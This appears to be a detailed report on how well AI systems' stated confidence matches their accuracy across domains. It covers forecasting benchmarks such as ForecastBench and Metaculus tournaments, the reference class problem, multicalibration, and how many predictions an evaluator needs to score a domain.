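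Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gap, scoring 71.2% overall but 88.9% on applied subjects and 48.5% on natural science. Its run was incomplete, covering 981 questions, and because it was the most extreme of 33 models, some of its gap is probably due to chance. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) provides some independent support for the weakness in science. It tested four small open models on trivia questions and measured confidence from token probabilities instead of written numbers. For all four, confidence was least informative on science and technology.

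### Medicine, law and forecasting

Studies of medical and legal AI often find overconfidence. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) reviews research on models that interpret medical images and text, and reports that they are consistently overconfident and that their calibration worsens on data unlike their training data. The mildly underconfident medical model described earlier is an exception.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a pilot test in which GPT-6 Luna was given 1,000 questions and asked to choose the legal ruling that fitted a case. When none of the rulings offered was correct, the model still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Ignoring answers below 90% confidence removed many of the wrong choices, but finding a suitable threshold required questions with known answers.

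*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) counted how often a system reached a wrong legal conclusion while rating its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10. Meta AI did so in 31.7% of all cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. These figures do not measure calibration, because they leave out how often confident answers were right. Both legal studies found serious errors in law, but neither tested the same systems in the same way on other subjects, so they do not show that law is an unusually weak domain.

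Developers could make such comparisons easier by publishing calibration figures for their models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) checked technical reports from nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none that reported calibration, even as a single overall figure. Users therefore have to rely on outside studies, which cover different models and subjects.

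Forecasting ability also varies by subject. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) gave four models 25 questions in each of six categories. The models were right on 84% to 88% of geopolitical questions, but only 40% to 56% of financial ones and 48% to 60% of sports ones. Part of this gap may reflect base rates, because always answering "no" is usually correct where dramatic events are rare.

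The accuracy figures are safer to use than the Brier scores. In geopolitics, GPT-4.1 has 88% accuracy but a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, its Brier score would have been at most 0.34, which would require 50% confidence in every right answer and 100% in every wrong one. The scoring may have treated some confident "no" answers as high probabilities of "yes".

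*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) also reports that every model did notably better on politics than on economics. The evidence on sport conflicts. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 76% of 83 sports questions in the Kalshi test, far above the accuracy in Karkar and Chopra's test. The two tests used different models and different questions, and the label "sport" covers both hard questions, such as a match between equals, and easy ones, such as a champion playing a beginner.

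### When the average is the right number

An overall score is less noisy than the domain scores behind it. In the opening example, the standard error of the share of true claims is about 1.3 percentage points overall and 4.9 in domain B. Cacioli randomly divided the questions in the 33-model study into halves. The models' overall discrimination scores had a correlation of 0.87 between the two halves, but a single model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses across the six subject groups typically had a correlation of only 0.16. Most of the apparent differences between a model's scores in different subjects would therefore not reappear reliably on new questions.

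Searching a long list of domain scores for the worst one will also turn up false alarms. Suppose a system makes 50 claims with 80% confidence in each of twenty domains and is perfectly calibrated in all of them. In its worst domain, typically only about 69% of its claims will come true, just by chance.

An overall score also gives a single ranking, which is useful to a company that can buy only one system and will use it for everything. If the company's mix of questions matches the test's, the test average is the right estimate of how well the system will do. Few users' questions will match a published benchmark that closely. ForecastBench, for instance, combines questions from prediction markets and from databases, and a user may care about only one kind.

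Users with a different mix of questions can calculate their own average from the domain scores. For someone with equal numbers of questions in A and B, the Brier score would be 0.213, and about 71% of claims given an 80% chance would come true. This calculation doesn't work for discrimination, because the domain scores don't measure pairs of answers from different domains.

Even users whose questions match the test's mix of domains can benefit from a separate score for each domain, because they usually know what a question is about before they act on the answer. In the opening example, someone who knew the system's record in domain B could have ignored its claims there and gained 260 points instead of 200.

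## What do the public records of AI forecasters show?

The best-known public tests of AI forecasters are ForecastBench and the tournaments on Metaculus. Both use questions about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own research, notes that most earlier claims of AI matching the best humans relied on questions that had already resolved. In 2026, the leading systems also roughly matched the best human forecasters in live tests, at least on questions that resolve within months.

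### How ForecastBench keeps score

The Forecasting Research Institute sets 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, based on sources such as Wikipedia, Yahoo Finance and a database of armed conflicts. One, set in September 2025, asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before December 27 than its 30-day average over roughly the past year. The other half are market questions, which come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

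Forecasters who join at different times answer different questions, so their raw Brier scores are hard to compare. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes how the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. For example, a market might give an event an 80% chance while a system gives it 90%. If the event happens, the system's adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, which is better than the market. If it doesn't, the score is 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17, which is worse.

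Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster together. This allows comparisons between forecasters who never answered the same question. If superforecasters beat model A by 0.03 on one set of questions, and model B beats model A by 0.02 on another, the superforecasters should be about 0.01 better than B. The uncertainty grows with each comparison in the chain. If each of those two gaps has a standard error of 0.01, the inferred gap has a standard error of about 0.014, which is larger than the gap itself.

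Since March 2026, the leaderboard has reported results as a Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

On this index, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time but scores only 51.

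Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first described the index as strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, then corrected this after readers objected. On a single question, the index is the linear score reversed, so it rewards exaggeration. With ten independent questions, the report with the best expected score is already very close to the honest one, and ForecastBench scores each system on hundreds. The leaderboard averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so converting them to the index does not change the ranking within each question type.

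The overall score is the plain average of the dataset score and the market score. In *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) counted 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset questions for the superforecasters. Each of their market questions therefore has about nine times the weight of a dataset question, so a few surprising outcomes on market questions could noticeably change their overall score.

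### Level with the superforecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had likely matched superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The top system, built by Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

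The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but they do not prove it either, because a small test could easily give the same result for two forecasters whose accuracy was quite different.

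The institute warned that it last collected superforecasts in 2024, that the statistical link between those forecasts and today's systems weakens with time, and that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve. Many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the institute thought the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Cassi's system did rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named AI system had done before. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up figures and base rates. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters, but early positions on that board do not always last. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*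 points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March 2026, and three had fallen below them by mid-April.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the result. *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, objects that ForecastBench compares steadily improving AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although earlier research had found that teams forecast better than individuals. The company says about eight people answered each question, while even a basic commercial order gets at least 16.

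These are good reasons to read "parity with superforecasters" narrowly. The AI systems have matched the median forecast of a group of busy individuals, which may be less accurate than the forecast a client of Good Judgment would receive. These reasons do not establish how large any difference is, and Good Judgment admits that its own comparisons with language models use only a small sample. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December. Good Judgment expects little from the new round if the design stays the same.

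The company also objects that some systems may just repeat market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants on its main leaderboard the price for each market question, usually from ten days before forecasts are due. In 2025 Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. However, GPT-4.5 is an old model, and its forecasts are not evidence of how Cassi's system works.

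Good Judgment cites a more recent test, in which the Financial Times had an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The system did about as well as the market and, according to its written explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment adds that before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. That single success is very weak evidence that the superforecasters are more accurate, because if the market was at 92%, the outcome favours them by only 1 to 0.92.

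### Does anyone beat the market price?

Dominus tested whether forecasters improve on the market price, using 527 entries that each had at least 50 resolved market questions as of August 2026. It resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times to see how much the entry's average adjusted score could vary by luck. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price, and none was significantly better.

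If all 527 entries were exactly as good as the market, about 13 would look significantly better by chance. The correction addresses this by limiting the expected share of false alarms among accepted results to 5%. Cassi's system came closest to beating the market, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.004. It would have passed the correction only if more than 40 entries had p-values about as low, but the only other p-value below 0.03 was the superforecasters', at 0.017.

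Dominus argues that Cassi's system and the superforecasters deserve an uncorrected test, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. On average, Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's, and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better. The argument works well for the superforecasters, whose reputation came from earlier tournaments. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled out Cassi's system after it had topped the leaderboard on much the same questions. Luck on those questions would have helped the system both get noticed and pass the test.

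Dominus is a pseudonym, so the analysis must be judged by its method. Most of the method matches ForecastBench's documentation. Bastani and colleagues confirm that the adjustment for market questions uses the market's Brier score and that the two question types have equal weight. Applying the published Brier Index formula to Dominus's figure for the superforecasters also gives 75.6, the number on the leaderboard. The count of 442 cannot be checked against the documentation; it comes from code that Dominus has published.

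However, Dominus's headline finding, that the 442 entries did worse than the price they were given, is described incorrectly. The significance test compared them with the market price on the day forecasts were due. That price is about ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 on the 3,175 questions where both prices are known. An entry could therefore have improved on the price it received and still be among the 442. The newer price is a fair standard for a system that can look it up online, but a harsh one for a model that has only the prompt.

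In a simpler comparison from the same analysis, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) scored no better than copying the supplied price onto every question would have. This count does not account for luck, but it supports the main conclusion that most entries add no information beyond the price.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
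| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the supplied price | 70.9 |
| Copies the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

These figures are for August 2026 and are not comparable with those from other months. The superforecasters' index on market questions was 80.3 in April and had fallen by August, even though they had made no new forecasts and their advantage over the market was unchanged. It fell because ForecastBench subtracts each question's difficulty and then adds back the average difficulty of all market questions, which had risen by more than a third.

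### What a supplied price changes

A Brier score measures how good a forecast is, regardless of where its information came from. Subtracting the score of the supplied price shows what the forecaster added. In the table, ForecastBench's own models score about 16 points better when given the price, but this isn't evidence of greater skill, because they would have scored higher still by copying it.

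The most relevant measure depends on whether the user has a market price. For someone who can look up a question on Polymarket, it is the improvement over that price. Most questions that a business or a government department asks have no market, so the most relevant figures for them come from models working without a price. When ForecastBench's own models forecast market questions without the price, they did barely better than always saying 50%. Those models also had no news search, so a full system like Cassi's might do much better without the price.

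Comparing forecasters with the market does not change their ranking when they have all answered the same questions. *Beyond Brier* explains that the market price's score on each question is the same for everyone, so subtracting it shifts every forecaster's score equally. The comparison only shows which forecasters are worse than using the market price alone. It also does not show how a forecaster reached its number. In several leading anonymous entries, more than 40% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price, but a system that reached the same probability by reasoning would look the same as one that copied it.

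The superforecasters also had the market price for all 90 market questions in their set. One wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right. Like Cassi's record, theirs therefore measures how well a forecaster adjusts a market price.

A forecaster can also score worse than the market and still add information that the market price lacks. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, the market price implies 70% and a system forecasts 48%. The system's forecast is further from the true chance, but the average of the two is 59%, which is closer than either. A buyer who wants to combine an AI forecast with a market price should score the combination.

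The mix of questions also affects average scores. In half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price is within five points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for improvement. If the market price is 3% and the true chance is 1%, a perfect forecaster improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0004. If the price is 50% and the true chance is 60%, the improvement is 0.01, or 25 times as much. A system that is valuable on uncertain questions could look ordinary if its average includes many nearly settled ones.

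Traders can avoid this problem by betting only where they disagree with the price. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the company FutureSearch bets on questions where its AI's forecast differs from the market price, and a $100,000 portfolio gained 6% between June and September 2026. A developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The developer's return is much larger but probably less informative, because it was the sixth-best in the history of the prediction market Kalshi, and any list of the biggest winners will include some very lucky people.

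### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments that avoids several of the problems with ForecastBench's human comparison. Ten professional forecasters with strong records answer the same questions as the bots, in the same week. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals have three days for each question and can discuss it with one another, while the bots answer in the last hour and a half and cannot see the professionals' forecasts.

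Metaculus then combines each side's forecasts into a team forecast, usually by taking the median. It picks the ten bots for the team by their results on a separate set of questions, so a bot can't get in through luck on the questions that decide the match. Singling out Cassi's system doesn't rule out that kind of luck.

For a yes-or-no question, the score is the bots' log score minus the professionals' log score, multiplied by 100. A log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a negative difference means the professionals did better. The last column translates the average into a typical case, where the professionals gave 70% to what happened.

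| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 63% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 59% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 70% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap of 0.26 points, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and the interval in the table. The true equivalent of the professionals' 70% could therefore be anywhere between about 66% and 74%. The summer gap is the smallest yet, but it is measured less precisely than the spring gap, and the improvement between the two seasons could easily be luck. The improvement since 2025 is far too large to be luck. Metaculus had not yet published either of the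 2026 results when Good Judgment wrote in July that the professionals had led every tournament by a large margin.

An average near zero can come from two different records. Metaculus reports that in spring the professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though there were too few questions of each type to rely on the pattern.

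The result also applies only to the best bots working as a team. In summer, four of the ten professionals each outscored every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. An AI forecaster picked at random is therefore unlikely to be as accurate as a professional.

### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, and humans came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat entries from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

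The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval, though it makes a better headline. It has only about fifty questions, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes, and luck plays a large part. Its human entrants may not be the world's best forecasters. It also gives the most points to entrants who were closest to the truth for longest, which may favour a program that can check the news every hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, although its author works with Preseen and thinks AI forecasters are now close to human performance.

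A high rank among hundreds of entrants can also overstate a forecaster's skill when most of the others answered fewer questions. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also came 33rd among those, in the bottom half.

### Conditional questions and long horizons

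Governments often want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute think that AI is still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions but expect gradual improvement, and they are preparing a new test. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts, so for now their customers are relying on a skill with no good public record.

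A track record of conditional forecasts is slow to build because each forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, 1,000 forecasts will yield about 200 scores. Even those scores do not show whether the condition caused the outcome. For example, a party may win an election because the economy is bad, and the economy may then stay bad for reasons unrelated to the winner.

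The institute gets around this by using *Freeciv*, a free strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can repeatedly reload a saved game, change one decision and play on. They can then compare a system's causal forecasts with the change's actual effects, which is impossible with a real election. Alexander hopes the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions will be similar in the game and in the real world, but nobody has shown that yet.

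No public records cover several years. ForecastBench has questions about periods from a week to ten years, but Good Judgment observed in April 2026 that few had resolved and that most of those that had were short-term. The Metaculus Cup covers four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks humans still have an advantage when forecasting years ahead, but AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

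The first long-range questions to resolve may also be misleading. "Will a human set foot on Mars by 2030?" can resolve "yes" on any day, but it can resolve "no" only at the deadline. Early resolutions will therefore include too many "yes" outcomes, and a forecaster who rightly gave low probabilities will look worse than they should.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have most clearly done badly at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI solved one in September. A single miss like this is weak evidence, since 5% events do happen, but Alexander says that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

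Alexander also cites a long list of other failures compiled by the writer Benjamin Todd, but adds that some experts see no problem. If superforecasters do keep underestimating AI progress, an AI system that only matches them will also forecast it poorly.

However, many of these misses may come from a single mistake, since someone who underestimates the general pace of AI will guess too low on revenue, mathematics and coding alike. Forecasters have also done better on some narrower questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared predictions of benchmark scores with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. But the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, it was 60% when the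 best score was 72.6%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's own projections erred in the same direction. In October 2025 it extended the trend on ForecastBench and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026. By March 2026 it had pushed the estimate to May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028. Two months of that delay came solely from switching to the Brier Index, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. The institute announced likely parity in July 2026, ten months earlier than its March estimate.

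## Which domains should be scored separately, and how many predictions does each need?

ForecastBench scores market questions separately from dataset questions, but an evaluator could also divide the same questions by subject, country or time horizon. A system's record can look quite different under each division.

Suppose an AI system gives an 80% chance that Brazil's central bank will cut interest rates within three months. To decide how far to trust this number, a user could check how often the system's earlier 80% forecasts came true. The answer depends on which forecasts the user counts, as these invented figures show.

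| Earlier 80% forecasts | Number | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 2,000 | 80% |
| Economics | 400 | 76% |
| Brazil | 60 | 65% |
| Resolving within three months | 900 | 84% |
| Whether an official body will take a certain step | 150 | 88% |
| All four features | 2 | 100% |

The last row contains the most similar questions, but two forecasts are almost no evidence. If only 65% of such forecasts came true in the long run, two in a row would still come true 42% of the time.

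### Why no class is the right one

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn described it in 1866, and Alan Hájek gave a modern account in 2007. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates it with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended but only 10 paid for. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred, who attended, is a Canadian and a former Boy Scout. The chance that he did not pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. There were no other Canadian Scouts to compare him with.

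(These particular figures happen to settle the matter. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people did, so at least one of the payers was both, and that can only be Alfred. If 20 people had paid, the puzzle would stand.)

Reliabilists, who judge a belief by the reliability of the process that produced it, face the same difficulty, which they call the generality problem. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) gives the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. The process behind Smith's belief can be described as identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, which usually works, or as identifying a tree's species from behind a solid obstruction (here, a pane of glass), which usually doesn't.

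Broad classes combine beliefs that deserve very different amounts of trust. For example, a quick glance is enough to see a tree in the backyard, but not to count its leaves. Narrow classes can make nonsense look reliable. Conee and Feldman imagine that Jones counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm because he thinks nine is the magic number for elms. If only elm leaves have that many notches, a class containing just this inference has a perfect record.

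Conee and Feldman wanted a general rule that picks one class for each belief and yields sensible verdicts about which beliefs are justified. After reviewing the proposals, they called the prospects for such a rule "worse than bleak".

### Classes that an evaluator can use

Evaluators have an easier task because they can publish several scores instead of picking one class. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman made a similar point about basketball. Someone who watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her shots can tell that her technique is reliable, even if they can't describe it exactly.

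Some of the philosophers' proposals are still useful as advice. Mark Heller argued that the right class varies with context, which suits evaluation. A bond trader needs separate scores for economic questions by country, while a newspaper may care more about the time horizon.

*The Generality Problem Naturalized* (Olsson, 2011) treats part of the problem as an empirical question about whether people classify in the same way. They often do. In a study by Eleanor Rosch and colleagues, at least 530 of 540 responses named an object with the same middle-level word, like "dog" instead of "animal" or "labrador". Evaluators should likewise prefer labels that users will recognise before they ask a question, such as "elections". But people can agree on a label even if the system is much better at some questions under it than others.

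James Beebe proposes using the broadest class that nobody can divide into parts with different success rates. Critics replied that this may make the classes too narrow, because anyone can divide a class into its true and false beliefs. An evaluator can avoid this by allowing only divisions that can be made before the outcome is known and that leave enough forecasts in each part to measure its success rate.

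A sensible approach is to start with subjects that users recognise and where errors would harm them most, then divide these further where earlier tests found differences. Language is a good candidate for further division. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested eight model families in more than 100 languages and found that models built mainly for English, such as LLaMA 3, were well calibrated only in English.

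Difficulty ratings by human experts seem less useful. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) analysed 22 models' answers to the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, but the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models.

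### Calibration on every group at once

Another response to the reference class problem is to require calibration in many overlapping classes at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, called this multicalibration and proposed it as a safeguard against discrimination. Suppose few people in a community repay their loans, and a bank assigns every member the community's average probability of repaying. Its forecasts are calibrated for the community as a whole but too low for the members who are good borrowers.

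Calibration for every possible group would require perfect predictions, since a group could be a single person. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only for a chosen collection of reasonably large groups whose members a program can identify from the data available in advance.

A predictor is calibrated on a group to within a tolerance α if, for each probability v it assigns, the share of the group's events given that probability that happen is within α of v. (The formal version ignores a small fraction of cases with rare values of v.) A predictor is multicalibrated if this holds for every group in the collection. The interest-rate forecast would count towards both the "Brazil" and "economics" groups, and the predictor would have to be calibrated on each.

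A predictor that fails can be corrected with a simple loop:

1. For each group and each stated probability, compare the probability with the share of those events that happened.
2. If a gap exceeds the tolerance, change those forecasts to the observed share.
3. Check every group again, because the changed forecasts now count under a different probability in the other groups they belong to.
4. Stop when no gap exceeds the tolerance.

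Suppose a system gives 400 claims an 80% chance. A hundred are about Brazil's economy, and 60 of those are true. The other 300 are split evenly among economics elsewhere, other Brazilian subjects, and subjects involving neither, and 80 claims in each set are true. The evaluator checks only two groups, all economics claims and all claims about Brazil, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points.

| Forecasts after each correction | Brazil's economy | Economics elsewhere | Other Brazilian subjects | Neither | Brier score |
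|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.1900 |
| Economics at 80% becomes 70% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 80% | 0.1850 |
| Brazil at 70% becomes 60% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 80% | 0.1825 |
| Economics at 70% becomes 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.1800 |

The loop ends with the right probability for Brazil's economy, although nobody listed it as a group. The first correction also worsened the forecasts for economics elsewhere, and the third repaired them.

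As in calibeating, each correction lowers the Brier score by the square of the gap it removes, multiplied here by the share of forecasts it changes. The first correction lowered the score by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The score can't fall below zero, so the loop must eventually stop. Multicalibration therefore hardly reduces accuracy and often improves it.

It does need a lot of data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the number of resolved cases needs to grow no faster than

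log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5),

where γ is the smallest group's share of all cases. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles this figure. Halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45, and halving the smallest group's share multiplies it by 2.8. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) gives a newer bound in which the groups add a separate term, the logarithm of their number divided by the square of the tolerance. Halving the tolerance only quadruples that term. These formulas omit constants, and *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) defines the cost by the worst case, so they show how the cost grows but not how many questions to write.

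Roth and Tolbert give a more concrete figure for a related procedure that reconciles two predictors. The procedure collects the cases where one predictor's probability exceeds the other's by more than a set amount. The observed frequency in those cases can't match both predictions, so at least one predictor is wrong, and the procedure corrects it. If both predictors start with a Brier score of at most 0.1, getting them to agree within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence, would take about 34,000 resolved cases, again ignoring constants. A hospital network might have that many, but ForecastBench, with 500 new questions every two weeks, would need more than two and a half years to collect them.

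The cases must also resemble the ones the system will face. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies multicalibration to language models, grouping answers by topic and by the model's written reasoning. Among answers about computer security with 70–80% confidence, grouping by reasoning revealed errors in opposite directions that a check by topic alone would have missed. According to the paper, developers need labelled examples from the right domain, and corrections learned in one domain may not work in another.

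An evaluator who only wants to score a system can do the first step of the loop and publish the gaps. If developers then correct the system, they need new questions to test it.

### How many predictions a domain needs

Checking one probability in one domain is much cheaper than multicalibration. Suppose an evaluator wants to measure how often a system's 80% forecasts come true, to within 5 percentage points and with 95% confidence. The number of independent forecasts required is

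n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246.

Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of forecasts needed. Checking forecasts near 80% takes 62 of them for a margin of 10 points, about 246 for 5 points, and more than 6,000 for 1 point. If a fifth of the system's forecasts in a domain are near 80%, the domain needs about 1,230 questions for a 5-point margin.

If events forecast at 80% happen only 75% of the time in the long run, even a test with 246 forecasts will detect this 5-point error only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 530 forecasts.

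These figures assume that the forecasts succeed or fail independently, but ten questions about one election often don't. If the polls are wrong, forecasts of the winner, the margin and the next finance minister may all fail together. For clusters of m questions whose results have a correlation of r, the required number is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r.

With ten questions per event and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the evaluator needs about 910 forecasts on 91 events. An evaluator who overlooks the correlation and stops at 246 forecasts has the equivalent of only 66 independent ones, and a margin of nearly 10 points instead of 5. Adding questions about the same events helps less and less, and the 5-point margin requires at least 74 events no matter how many questions each has.

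Running a system repeatedly on the same question creates clusters too. NIST distinguishes a system's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, which is what a user with a new question needs to know. Repeated runs can measure accuracy on the benchmark's own questions very precisely, but the estimate for the wider set has a larger margin of error because it also depends on which questions the benchmark happens to include.

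Whether to add questions or repeat runs depends on where the variation in results comes from. In NIST's analysis, models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one on reading tables and one on spotting invalid arguments. Results on the table problems varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. Adding questions is therefore more useful for testing table reading, while repeating runs is more useful for testing whether models can spot invalid arguments.

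### Testing many domains

The more domains an evaluator checks, the more likely at least one false alarm becomes. With 20 independent domains and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 64%.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each domain must reach a p-value of 0.0025. Keeping the 5-point margin then requires about 585 forecasts per domain instead of 246.

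The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and so on. It flags every domain up to the last one whose p-value is below its threshold. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and the rest are larger than 0.05, it flags three domains, while the simpler correction flags one. The procedure allows some false alarms but keeps their expected share of the flagged domains to at most 5%. It is a good way to choose which domains to investigate further, but the stricter correction is better for a public claim that a system is unsafe to use in a particular domain.

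*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to its main tests and labels most analyses of individual benchmarks as exploratory, with uncorrected p-values. This lets readers distinguish the main results from the tentative ones.

No correction works if the evaluator chooses domains by looking at the outcomes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in city A and 20% in city B. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The mayor of city A complains that the forecaster greatly overestimated the chance of rain on the city's sunny days, but "sunny days in city A" isn't a fair domain because nobody could have told in advance which days would be sunny.

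Subtler versions of this mistake are common. An evaluator might notice several failures in March and report "March" as a weak domain, or merge a weak subject into a strong one after seeing both scores. A simple safeguard is to split the resolved questions randomly into two halves, with all questions about the same event in the same half, then search for weak domains in one half and test them on the other. The multicalibration loop has a similar problem, because each correction determines which forecasts it examines next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address this by limiting how much any single case can influence the corrections.

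### Scores for small domains

Some domains will never have 246 forecasts near any single probability. For these domains, partial pooling makes better use of the data by combining their records with those of other domains.

Suppose that on average 80% of a system's 80% forecasts come true, and that the long-run figure varies between domains with a standard deviation of 5 points. A standard method, the beta-binomial model, then treats each domain as if it had started with 63 extra forecasts, 80% of which came true. (The 63 comes from 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² − 1.) If 12 of 20 forecasts in a small domain come true, the pooled estimate is

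(12 + 50.4) / (20 + 63) ≈ 75%.

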